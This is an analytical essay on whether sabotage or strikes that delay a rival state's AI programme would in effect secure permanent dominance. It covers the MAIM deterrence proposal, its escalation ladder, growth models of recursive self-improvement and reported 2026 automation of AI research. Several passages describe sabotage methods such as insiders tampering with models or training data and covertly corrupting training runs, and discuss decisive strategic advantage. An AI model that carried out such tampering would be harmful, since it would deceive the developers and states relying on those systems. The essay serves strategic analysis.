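# Compounding AI leads: whether delaying a rival amounts to permanent dominance

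## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A slowing strike is an attack by one state on another's artificial intelligence (AI) programme, by sabotage, cyberattack or missiles, whose stated aim is only delay. Suppose a state disables the main data centres where its rival trains its most advanced AI models. The attacking government announces that it wants only a few months' delay, and it keeps its own AI programme running. If better AI speeds up the development of the next generation of AI, those few months may be enough to make the attacker's lead permanent. The rival would then have reason to treat the attack as a bid for permanent dominance, even if the announcement was honest.

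The attacker is the state that carries out a slowing strike, and the target is the state that suffers it. The leader is the state with the more capable AI systems, and the follower is the state behind it. Either the leader or the follower may be the attacker.

Slowing strikes are a kind of preventive attack. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discusses such attacks in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He describes a preventive attack on AI as a state's attempt to stop or merely slow a rival's real or imagined progress. The attacker might target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, researchers or investors. Mueller points out that nearly all the methods are familiar from past action against states developing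 nuclear weapons. He says a follower may strike because it expects the leader to become far more powerful, while a leader may strike to preserve its advantage.

### Compounding, time leads and capability gaps

Progress compounds when being more capable makes the next improvement come faster, just as a larger savings balance earns more interest. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion thread for an online reading group, KatjaGrace (2014) asked why people expect invested money to grow steadily but intelligence to explode abruptly. One participant answered that a mind working on its own design is an entirely new field of investment.

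That process is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. This is the strongest form of compounding, but AI that merely assists human researchers can also shorten the time to the next model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish the two in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reserving the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development.

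There are two ways to measure an AI lead. The time lead is how many months later the follower reaches a level the leader has reached. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same moment. If the leader reaches some level in January and the follower reaches it in July, the time lead is six months, and the capability gap in July is however much the leader has improved since January. With a six-month lead, the two states' systems may be hard to tell apart if progress is slow, but may differ greatly in power if it is fast.

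A strike first changes the time lead. If the attacker is three months ahead and stops the target's work completely for four months, its lead grows to seven months, provided that its own work continues as before and the target later resumes at its old pace. If the attacker is nine months behind, the same strike cuts the target's lead to five months. The threat to a state, however, comes from the capability gap, the difference in what the two sides' systems can do. Delaney makes this point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across all strategically important domains. He writes that there is no threshold that would give the United States supremacy if it got there a week before China. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its standing as a power. A few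 months of delay therefore matter only insofar as they lead to a large capability gap.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for attacks on AI programmes, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

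The trigger is the prospect of a "strategic monopoly", in which one state alone holds vastly more powerful AI. In the proposal, rivals fear this because the state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and use the AI against them. Hendrycks and Khoja name an intelligence recursion as the clearest warning sign, and describe it as a huge fleet of AI systems that engineer the next generation without human help. They do not think deterrence needs an exact line, and they expect states to clarify in continuing talks which developments would provoke them.

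The means of sabotage form an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues start it with espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished system performs badly. Open cyberattacks on power plants or data centre cooling follow, and then physical strikes on the data centres. At the top, the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. Delaney extends the upper rungs to nuclear weapons, including a detonation high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one below it.

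Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to understand this ladder in advance, hoping that sabotage then "cannot be misread". The target would recognise it as a warning about one project rather than the start of a general war. In the later essay with Khoja, Hendrycks adds that if all other communication has failed, the first and mildest attacks will show the target that it has crossed a line. Mazarr doubts this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that neither side could know when the other's research had become dangerous, and that each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

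MAIM is modelled on nuclear deterrence but relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. The saboteur acts when it sees a threatening project, before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this description and regard such sabotage as self-defence, though critics at RAND call the threat of it coercive.

When deterrence of this kind works, it slows both sides. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which AI development is slow because each state threatens to interfere with the other's progress, and the threat alone may be enough. Equal delay need not change who is ahead, but a slowing strike by a state that keeps its own programme running delays only the target.

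Delaney points to the same difference when he breaks MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops ASI. The second is that China will therefore delay American development by at least six months through attacks. The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and each of the others about 60%, given the claims before it, or roughly 25% for all three. On the third claim, he warns that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to restrain itself, and that this would make it easier for the United States to concede.

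The original proposal allows the more dangerous combination. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time essay that accompanied the paper, urges the United States to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks on rival AI projects while maintaining its own competitive edge, partly through domestic chip production. A government that did both could end up in the position of the attacker in the opening example.

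### The argument in premises

The case against treating such a strike as limited has five premises.

1. AI progress compounds: the more capable a state's AI is, the sooner its next improvement comes.
2. The leader adds to its gains faster than those gains spread to its rival.
3. A delay imposed on one side alone therefore opens a capability gap that the delayed side cannot close.
4. A gap of that kind gives the state ahead power over the other.
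5. The target believes premises 1 to 4, and it cannot rely on the attacker's restraint.

The conclusion is that the target treats the slowing strike as a bid for dominance, whatever the attacker announces.

MAIM's defenders and some of its critics describe the theory's first premise in similar terms. According to the Time essay, powerful AI may automate AI research itself, and so give the first nation to possess it "an expanding lead" in attack and defence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford summarises the proposal's claim that the first state to reach superintelligence would use its advantage to build still more powerful systems.

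Compounding alone does not give one state a lasting lead, because its rival may share in the gains. Premise 2 concerns diffusion, the spread of AI advances to rivals through publication, open models, imitation, hiring and theft. Suppose the leader makes a discovery that doubles the speed of its research. If the follower has the same discovery a month later, the leader has gained little, because both now work at the doubled speed. But if the follower needs two years, the leader has had two years of faster research, and the results will have sped up its work again. The premise can be true even if secrets leak steadily, as long as the leader finds new ones faster than they leak.

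Premise 3 contains the word "therefore", but it doesn't follow from the first two premises. Those could be true and the gap could still widen and then narrow, for instance because the leader runs into limits that the follower has not yet reached. Under premise 3, the gap is permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a permanent gap when they write that a first mover's advantage may last "indefinitely". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. Writers in this debate usually use AGI to mean AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of important tasks.

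The fourth premise is that a technical advantage becomes a political one. The standard term for the extreme case, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Under this definition, a state could have such an advantage and never use it. In the reading group on the book, KatjaGrace and others disagreed about whether the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 had qualified. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

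The argument doesn't need an advantage as large as the one Bostrom defines. Premise 4 requires only that a state be able to dictate terms to one particular rival, which it might manage even if it could not rule the world. Hendrycks and Khoja think any single weapon matters less than the ability of a state with vastly superior AI to develop and field one military breakthrough after another faster than its rivals could. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which gives a state a negligible chance of failing to get its way, from an overwhelming one, which lets it get its way with negligible losses. A leader that could defeat its rival, but would lose several of its own cities in doing so, would have only a decisive advantage and might well leave the rival alone.

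Premise 5 is about what the target believes, because its beliefs determine how it will react. The target's leaders may treat a ruinous strike as a passing nuisance if they do not accept premises 1 to 4, even when those premises are true. They may also go to war over a delay that they could have made up within a year, if they accept the premises when they are false. Mueller gives decision-makers' expectations more weight than the actual rate of AI progress when he considers whether states will attack. Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly enough to give any state absolute dominance, but he thinks perceptions are at least as important as reality. Whether the target would be right to see a bid for dominance depends on whether the first four premises are true.

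### Limited in aim and limited in effect

A strike can be limited in aim, meaning that the attacker wants only delay, or limited in effect, meaning that the target can still recover its position. If an attacker bent on dominance bungles the operation and delays its rival by only three weeks, the strike is limited in effect but not in aim. The argument depends on the reverse case, in which the attacker wants a delay of only a few months but the target never recovers.

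In the opening example, suppose that the target's spies obtain the records of the cabinet meeting that approved the strike. The records show that the attacker's ministers feared an accident in the target's laboratories, wanted four months for negotiations and never discussed dominance. The target now has excellent evidence about the attacker's aim but has learned nothing about whether it can make up the four months. If premises 1 to 3 hold, the attacker's lead grows while the target rebuilds, whatever the attacker intended. If premise 4 also holds, the attacker will soon have power over the target that it did not set out to acquire.

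The target could accept all this and still hope that the attacker will leave it in peace. The second half of premise 5 is a response to that hope. An attacker that wants only delay on the day of the strike may not hold back years later, when its government may have changed and the target can no longer resist. A state has what political scientists call a commitment problem when it cannot bind itself today not to use the greater power it will have later. A sincere attacker has this problem as much as a dishonest one, so the argument does not depend on bad faith.

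## What a delay does under different kinds of growth

According to Premise 3, a one-sided delay opens a capability gap that the delayed side cannot close. Simple arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose two states have equal AI programmes until one strikes the other's. Each programme's capability, A, is 1 on the day of the strike. Left alone, each would at first gain 1/24 of its capability a month, or about 4%. The strike halts the target's progress for three months while the attacker's continues, and the target then resumes with everything it had before.

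These numbers are illustrative. Real programmes may grow much faster or slower, and they learn from each other, unlike the two in the example.

### Three growth laws

Under linear growth, a programme gains the same amount every month however capable it already is. If t is the number of months since the strike, the attacker's capability is A = 1 + t/24. The target follows the same line three months later, so it is always 0.125 behind. That difference matters less as both programmes grow. The attacker is 9% more capable than the target after a year and 2% more after ten years.

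Under exponential growth, the monthly gain is a fixed proportion of A, like interest on savings. The law is dA/dt = A/24, which gives A = exp(t/24), so capability doubles every 16.6 months. The attacker's capability is always exp(3/24), or about 1.13, times the target's. The target never catches up, but it doesn't fall further behind in proportion.

Faster-than-exponential growth worries people who expect AI to do AI research. Here the proportional growth rate rises with capability. A simple version is dA/dt = A²/24, under which a programme that is twice as capable gains four times as much in a month. Its solution is A = 24/(24 − t), which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1.5. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the same pattern in an imaginary population that needs 1,000 years to double,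 then 500, then 250.

The target restarts three months late, so its capability under the hyperbolic law is 24/(27 − t), and the attacker's capability divided by the target's is (27 − t)/(24 − t). The table gives this ratio under each law.

| Months since the strike | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 21 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
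| 23 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.00 |
| Time lead throughout | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

When the target resumes work, the three laws are almost impossible to tell apart. Even after a year, the hyperbolic ratio is only 1.25. Nearly all the widening comes in the last few months, when the attacker goes from 8 to 24 while the target goes from 4 to 6.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same comparison for national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. If both follow the same hyperbolic law, the larger economy grows faster and its share of the total keeps rising. In that example the size difference exists from the start, whereas in a slowing strike the attacker creates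 it.

The three laws are all cases of an equation used in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is the size of an economy or population, s sets the overall pace and B measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Setting B to −1 gives linear growth, 0 gives exponential growth and 1 gives the hyperbolic law in the table. Any value above 0 makes growth faster than exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for the world economy since 10,000 BCE is 0.55. If the two AI programmes grew with that value of B and the same initial growth rate, the ratio at month 23 would be 1.28 instead of 4. This estimate describes economic history, not AI. The next section discusses how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress.

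### Why the time lead does not grow

Under all three laws, the target reaches every level exactly three months after the attacker. The target resumes at capability 1, the same level the attacker had on the day of the strike. Because the speed of progress in each law depends only on capability, not on the date or the rival's actions, the target then passes through the same levels as the attacker at the same intervals. Under the hyperbolic law, for example, the attacker reaches level 8 in month 21 and the target reaches it in month 24.

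The time gap stays the same under any growth law in which the speed of progress depends only on capability, however steep the law. If f(A) is the speed at capability A, the time needed to get from one level to another is the integral of dA/f(A) between them. That integral is the same for both programmes, so the original three-month gap stays at three months.

Compounding makes those three months matter more without lengthening the delay. How much they matter depends on how many times capability doubles in that time. At month 21, the hyperbolic attacker has just taken three months to double, so the target is one doubling behind. At month 23, the attacker has doubled twice in the previous three months, so its capability is four times the target's.

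The two measures are easy to confuse, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, confused them in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that a lead of a few months could be enough to take over the world even if AI progress is fairly gradual. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as progress was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent to those thirty years. This is an argument from analogy, and Kokotajlo admits that he is not a historian.

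He had also argued that a leading project which kept its discoveries secret would see its lead widen. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called this a big mistake. In his model, projects find new ideas at a rate proportional to the number they can already use. If every project hoards its ideas, the leader's surplus grows, but the follower stays the same number of months behind. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them increases, but if one entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at the top. He still believed that a given lead is worth more when progress is faster. The argument about slowing strikes depends on that belief, not on the idea that the lead lengthens by itself.

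Another weakness of the capability ratio is that it depends on what A measures. Suppose A is the quality of a state's algorithms and military usefulness rises with the square of A. Under exponential growth, the ratio of 1.13 in algorithms then becomes 1.28 in usefulness, though the two programmes are unchanged and the time lead is three months on either scale.

The same doubt applies to real figures. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), "effective training compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, had recently been doubling about every three months. At that pace, a three-month pause would leave the target with half the effective compute of its rival. But Forethought also equates about twelve tenfold increases in effective compute with four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models.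 One doubling is therefore only about a tenth of such a jump.

The result on time leads also matters when the attacker is the follower. Suppose the target is nine months ahead under the hyperbolic law when it suffers the three-month halt. It is still six months ahead afterwards and continues to pull away. Twelve months after the strike, the target is twice as capable as the attacker. Without the strike, it would have been four times as capable. Compounding helps the attacker only if the delay is longer than the target's lead. A shorter delay reduces that lead but does not put the attacker on course for dominance.

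### Infinite growth at month 24

At month 24 the hyperbolic formula divides by zero. The attacker's capability becomes infinite while the target's is 8. No AI programme can be infinitely capable, so the formula must be wrong by then, and it may well be wrong earlier.

A hyperbolic law can fit three centuries of data and still fail decades before its predicted infinity, as world population shows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a law to about 2,000 years of population figures, and it gave an infinite population in November 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with modern data. He found that a hyperbolic law with infinity in 2030 fits well from 1700 to 2000, but that population has fallen below the curve since then. He expects it to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030.

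Roodman had the same difficulty with the world economy. His fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, which he accepts is physically impossible. He suggests that the projection may show only a direction. Output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it may collapse if growth exhausts something essential such as natural resources.

In AI, training time might be the first thing to stop growth from following the hyperbolic law. Forethought estimates that training a new state-of-the-art system takes about three months. The hyperbolic programme takes three months to go from 4 to 8, but only six weeks to go from 8 to 16, which is half a training run. If no doubling can take less than three months, a three-month lead can never amount to more than one doubling. The ratio then stops rising at 2 and never reaches the 4 that the table gives for month 23.

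Training times may shrink, however. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that better algorithms will make experiments and training runs steadily quicker, as they have in the past. Forethought's rough theoretical limit is a doubling of effective compute every day or so. At that speed, three months would allow about ninety doublings. The size of the gap therefore depends on how short the doubling time can become, and we can't infer that from the infinity in the formula.

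### What happens at a ceiling

Physical limits also put a ceiling on capability, even if no one knows where it is. Suppose the two programmes follow the hyperbolic law until they reach a ceiling of 16. The attacker reaches it in the middle of month 23, when it is three times as capable as the target. By month 24 the target has reached 8, so the attacker is only twice as capable. A month and a half later the target also reaches 16, which closes the gap.

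A higher ceiling makes the temporary gap wider. With a ceiling of 1,000, the attacker would at one point be 126 times as capable as the target, but the target would still reach the ceiling three months after the attacker. The outcome is much the same if progress slows gradually on the way up, as in the logistic law, a standard model of a population running out of resources. The target reaches each level three months after the attacker, and the gap between them shrinks as both approach the ceiling.

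The physical ceiling for AI may be very high. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that effective compute could grow by about twelve factors of ten from better software, another six from better chip technology, and five more from building more chip factories without using energy from space. A programme that doubled its effective compute every day would cover all twenty-three in under three months. The attacker could then briefly be close to the ceiling while the target was still near the bottom.

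Even that gap would close unless the attacker used the interval to stop the target. It might strike again each time the target resumed work, seize the target's chips, or force the target's government to give up the programme. In each case, the first strike creates an opportunity for a later act that makes the lead permanent. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 4 when capability has a ceiling, because the temporary gap must give the attacker enough power to prevent the target's recovery.

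If growth has no ceiling, premise 3 is false under linear growth because the gap fades. It is true under exponential growth, but the permanent gap is only 13%, which few governments would regard as subjugation. A three-month pause creates a gap that is both lasting and large only under hyperbolic growth, and only for as long as growth stays hyperbolic.

### Pauses, losses of stock and slower growth

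In the example so far, the strike only delays the target by three months. A real strike might also destroy part of what the target had built, or slow its later growth. These kinds of damage have quite different effects.

A loss of stock removes some of the target's existing capability. If the strike halves A from 1 to 0.5, the target must first return to 1, which takes 12 months under linear growth, 16.6 months under exponential growth and 24 months under the hyperbolic law. The hyperbolic programme takes longest because at half its former capability it gains only a quarter as much each month. By then, the attacker has reached the point where the formula gives infinity. Compounding lengthens the delay here because the target has to repeat a slower part of the curve.

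The order reverses when the target is more advanced. A target that loses half its capability at level 8 needs 96 months to rebuild under linear growth, still 16.6 under exponential growth, and only 3 under hyperbolic growth. These figures assume that rebuilding is as hard as building was the first time. A state that still has its researchers and their notes would probably rebuild faster.

A lasting cut in the target's growth rate has a small effect at first, but the effect grows. Suppose both programmes grow exponentially and the strike makes the target grow 20% more slowly than before, without stopping it or destroying anything. The ratio of the attacker's level to the target's is 1.22 after 24 months, 1.49 after 48 months and 2.72 after ten years. The time lead also grows, because the target reaches the attacker's month-24 level in month 30 and its month-48 level in month 60. The earlier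 result about time leads does not apply here because the two programmes no longer follow the same growth law.

Under the hyperbolic law, a 20% cut at first does slightly less harm than the three-month pause. After a year the ratio is 1.20, compared with 1.25 for the pause. By month 21 the cut does more harm, with a ratio of 2.4 compared with 2. If the target recovers its old growth rate, the cut has the same effect as a pause. Under exponential growth, for example, two years at the reduced rate leave the target permanently 4.8 months behind. The target therefore most needs to know how long the damage will last.

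Missiles could do any of these kinds of damage, depending on what they hit. If they destroy a data centre's power supply or cooling equipment but leave the chips intact, work there pauses until engineers repair it. If they destroy the chips, the target loses stock, though it may still have copies of its AI models elsewhere. Attacks on chip factories or researchers would do more lasting harm, because they reduce the target's ability to make further progress.

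The effect of losing chips depends on how soon the target can replace them. According to Forethought, software can keep improving on a fixed amount of hardware, but the hardware limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. A target that loses a fifth of its chips would therefore still make progress, but more slowly. The slowdown need not be exactly a fifth, since progress also depends on ideas and data. If AI systems do most of the research, the slowdown would be greater, because the lost chips were also running many of the researchers.

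Forethought's estimates of build times give a rough idea of how long recovery would take, though Forethought made them to study the pace of AI progress rather than the effects of attacks. Manufacturing a new stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. If the target can buy replacements within months, it has suffered something close to a pause. If its suppliers refuse to sell, perhaps because they are allies of the attacker, the same loss lowers its growth rate for a long time.

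A corrupted training run harms the target least if the target discovers the fault quickly. It must then repeat the run, which takes about three months, while the rest of its research carries on. The harm is greater if the sabotage remains hidden. The target may use the faulty model to help design the next one, and its progress will be slower until someone discovers the fault. It may then have to check every other model it has trained since the corrupted run. Covert sabotage is below missiles on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, but a hidden fault that slows the target for two years could set it back further than a missile that cuts off its electricity for two months.

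## How strongly AI research feeds on itself

According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), AI companies already use their models, often before releasing them to the public, to develop the next ones. Premise 1 is therefore true in a weak sense, because better AI makes at least some research faster, but a permanent gap requires more than that. Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI progress speeds up by itself only if the help from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty.

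### When progress speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their study for Forethought, express this balance as r, the number of times AI software doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. They ask what would happen if the number of chips stayed the same once AI systems could do all the research on AI software.

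They illustrate the answer with a toy model. Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

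If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, or a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop this before then, as they would stop hyperbolic growth.

The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last. The workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. The table shows what other values of r imply.

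| r | Research needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | Linear |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | Exponential |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | Faster than exponential |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times | Faster than exponential |

In Roodman's growth equation, B is then 1 − 1/r. The hyperbolic law, where B is 1, is the extreme case in which doublings never become harder. In the earlier example of a three-month halt, if r were 2, the attacker would be 1.25 times as capable as the target in month 23, instead of four times. The ratio would not reach four until month 45.

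Even if r is low, a delay can open a large temporary gap. Eth and Davidson suggest that when AI systems first take over all the research, software might double in a month. With r at 0.7, it would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. If two equal programmes had both just reached that stage and a strike halted one for three months, the other would be about five times as capable when the target resumed. A year after the strike, it would be only about 1.7 times as capable. With r below 1, the gap would keep closing, but that would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to exploit the first few months.

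### Estimates of r

No one has observed fully automated AI research, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The simplest example covers many kinds of algorithm, which improved at a median rate of 28% a year for large problems, while employment and degrees in computing suggest that research effort grew by about 7% a year. That puts r at about 4, though Eth and Davidson consider the assumptions questionable.

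They give more weight to image recognition, for which the research institute Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Most of these are above 1, but none comes from the large language models on which automated research would probably depend. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for these models was at least as high as for image recognition.

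Eth and Davidson raise the estimates because training efficiency is only part of software progress. Better prompting and faster operation multiply the gains from better training, and counting them might double r. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were also getting more chips. Growth would be linear at the bottom of that range and much faster than exponential at the top. Forethought's study of three kinds of intelligence explosion gives a later estimate by Davidson and a colleague, who put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

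### Software, chip technology and chip production

That study distinguishes three loops through which better AI could lead to better AI still. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design now done by engineers at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories and mine the materials for them.

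Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Software is also the quickest loop, but Forethought considers it the least likely to accelerate by itself. It puts the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The chance is 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. Forethought calls these estimates very rough, and they exclude interference such as regulation or conflict.

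A strike on data centres would directly interrupt the software loop, because the AI systems doing the research, their experiments and the training of new models all run there. It would also interrupt any chip design that AI systems were doing there. Chip factories and the human engineers who improve them would keep working, often outside the target's territory. Forethought expects growth driven by software and chip technology to involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

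A brief strike therefore does the most relative damage if software can accelerate alone, because several doublings can then happen within a few months. If acceleration also needs new chip factories, each doubling takes much longer than that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. A strike on data centres that also serve paying customers would interrupt this loop too. But for now, AI companies finance most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so losing investors' confidence might matter more than losing sales.

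### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to a fast software loop is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need computing power. Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. If a company had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

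Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could find errors before an experiment begins, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts.

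The reply about small models is less persuasive if important discoveries work only in large ones, because small experiments might not reveal their benefit. In 2025 work that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this dependence. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms and T the computing power for training, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10 and capability reaches 100. Further discoveries then add nothing to capability until the company gets more chips. The formula simplifies real AI, but it shows how a software loop could run well at first and then stop.

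Researchers could settle much of the dispute by measuring how well extra researchers substitute for extra computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried this with data on how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. If experiments are the bottleneck, the target of a slowing strike cannot make up for lost chips with more AI researchers, but the attacker cannot get far ahead on better software alone.

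Eth and Davidson think the time needed for training would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut each training run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing power.

Data may be harder to replace. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, it may need human examples or real-world experience. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues on similar grounds that automated AI research need not lead quickly to general ability. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. If only the narrow abilities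 accelerated, a leader might be far ahead at optimising software but only slightly ahead at most of what a government or an army does.

They also describe "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up one part of the work and then reaches the limits of the rest. Suppose training requires two processes with equal computing costs. If AI made one of them free, the total cost would fall by only half, and any further gain would have to come from the other process.

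### What the companies have measured

Most figures on how much research AI now does come from the companies that sell AI. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's new code in May, and that engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day, on average, as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and a version called Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

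In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. A company could give a quarter of its research to AI and go no faster if the other three quarters determined when the next model was ready. In a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) published that September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

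Anthropic may have become less sure since then. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company later acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. A doubled pace would be a large change, but it could be a single jump to a new, steady speed.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This is far from the fully automated research in Eth and Davidson's model.

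OpenAI's researchers are using more AI. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report showing the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and test code with little supervision. Spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, with most of the rise after late July. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. Both figures started near zero, and they measure the money and computing OpenAI devotes to AI coding rather than how much sooner the next model will arrive.

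More recent reports support this. *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, says OpenAI rated a newer Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement in a system card dated 17 November 2026. It also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was starting to get onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that month that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up progress further over the next year.

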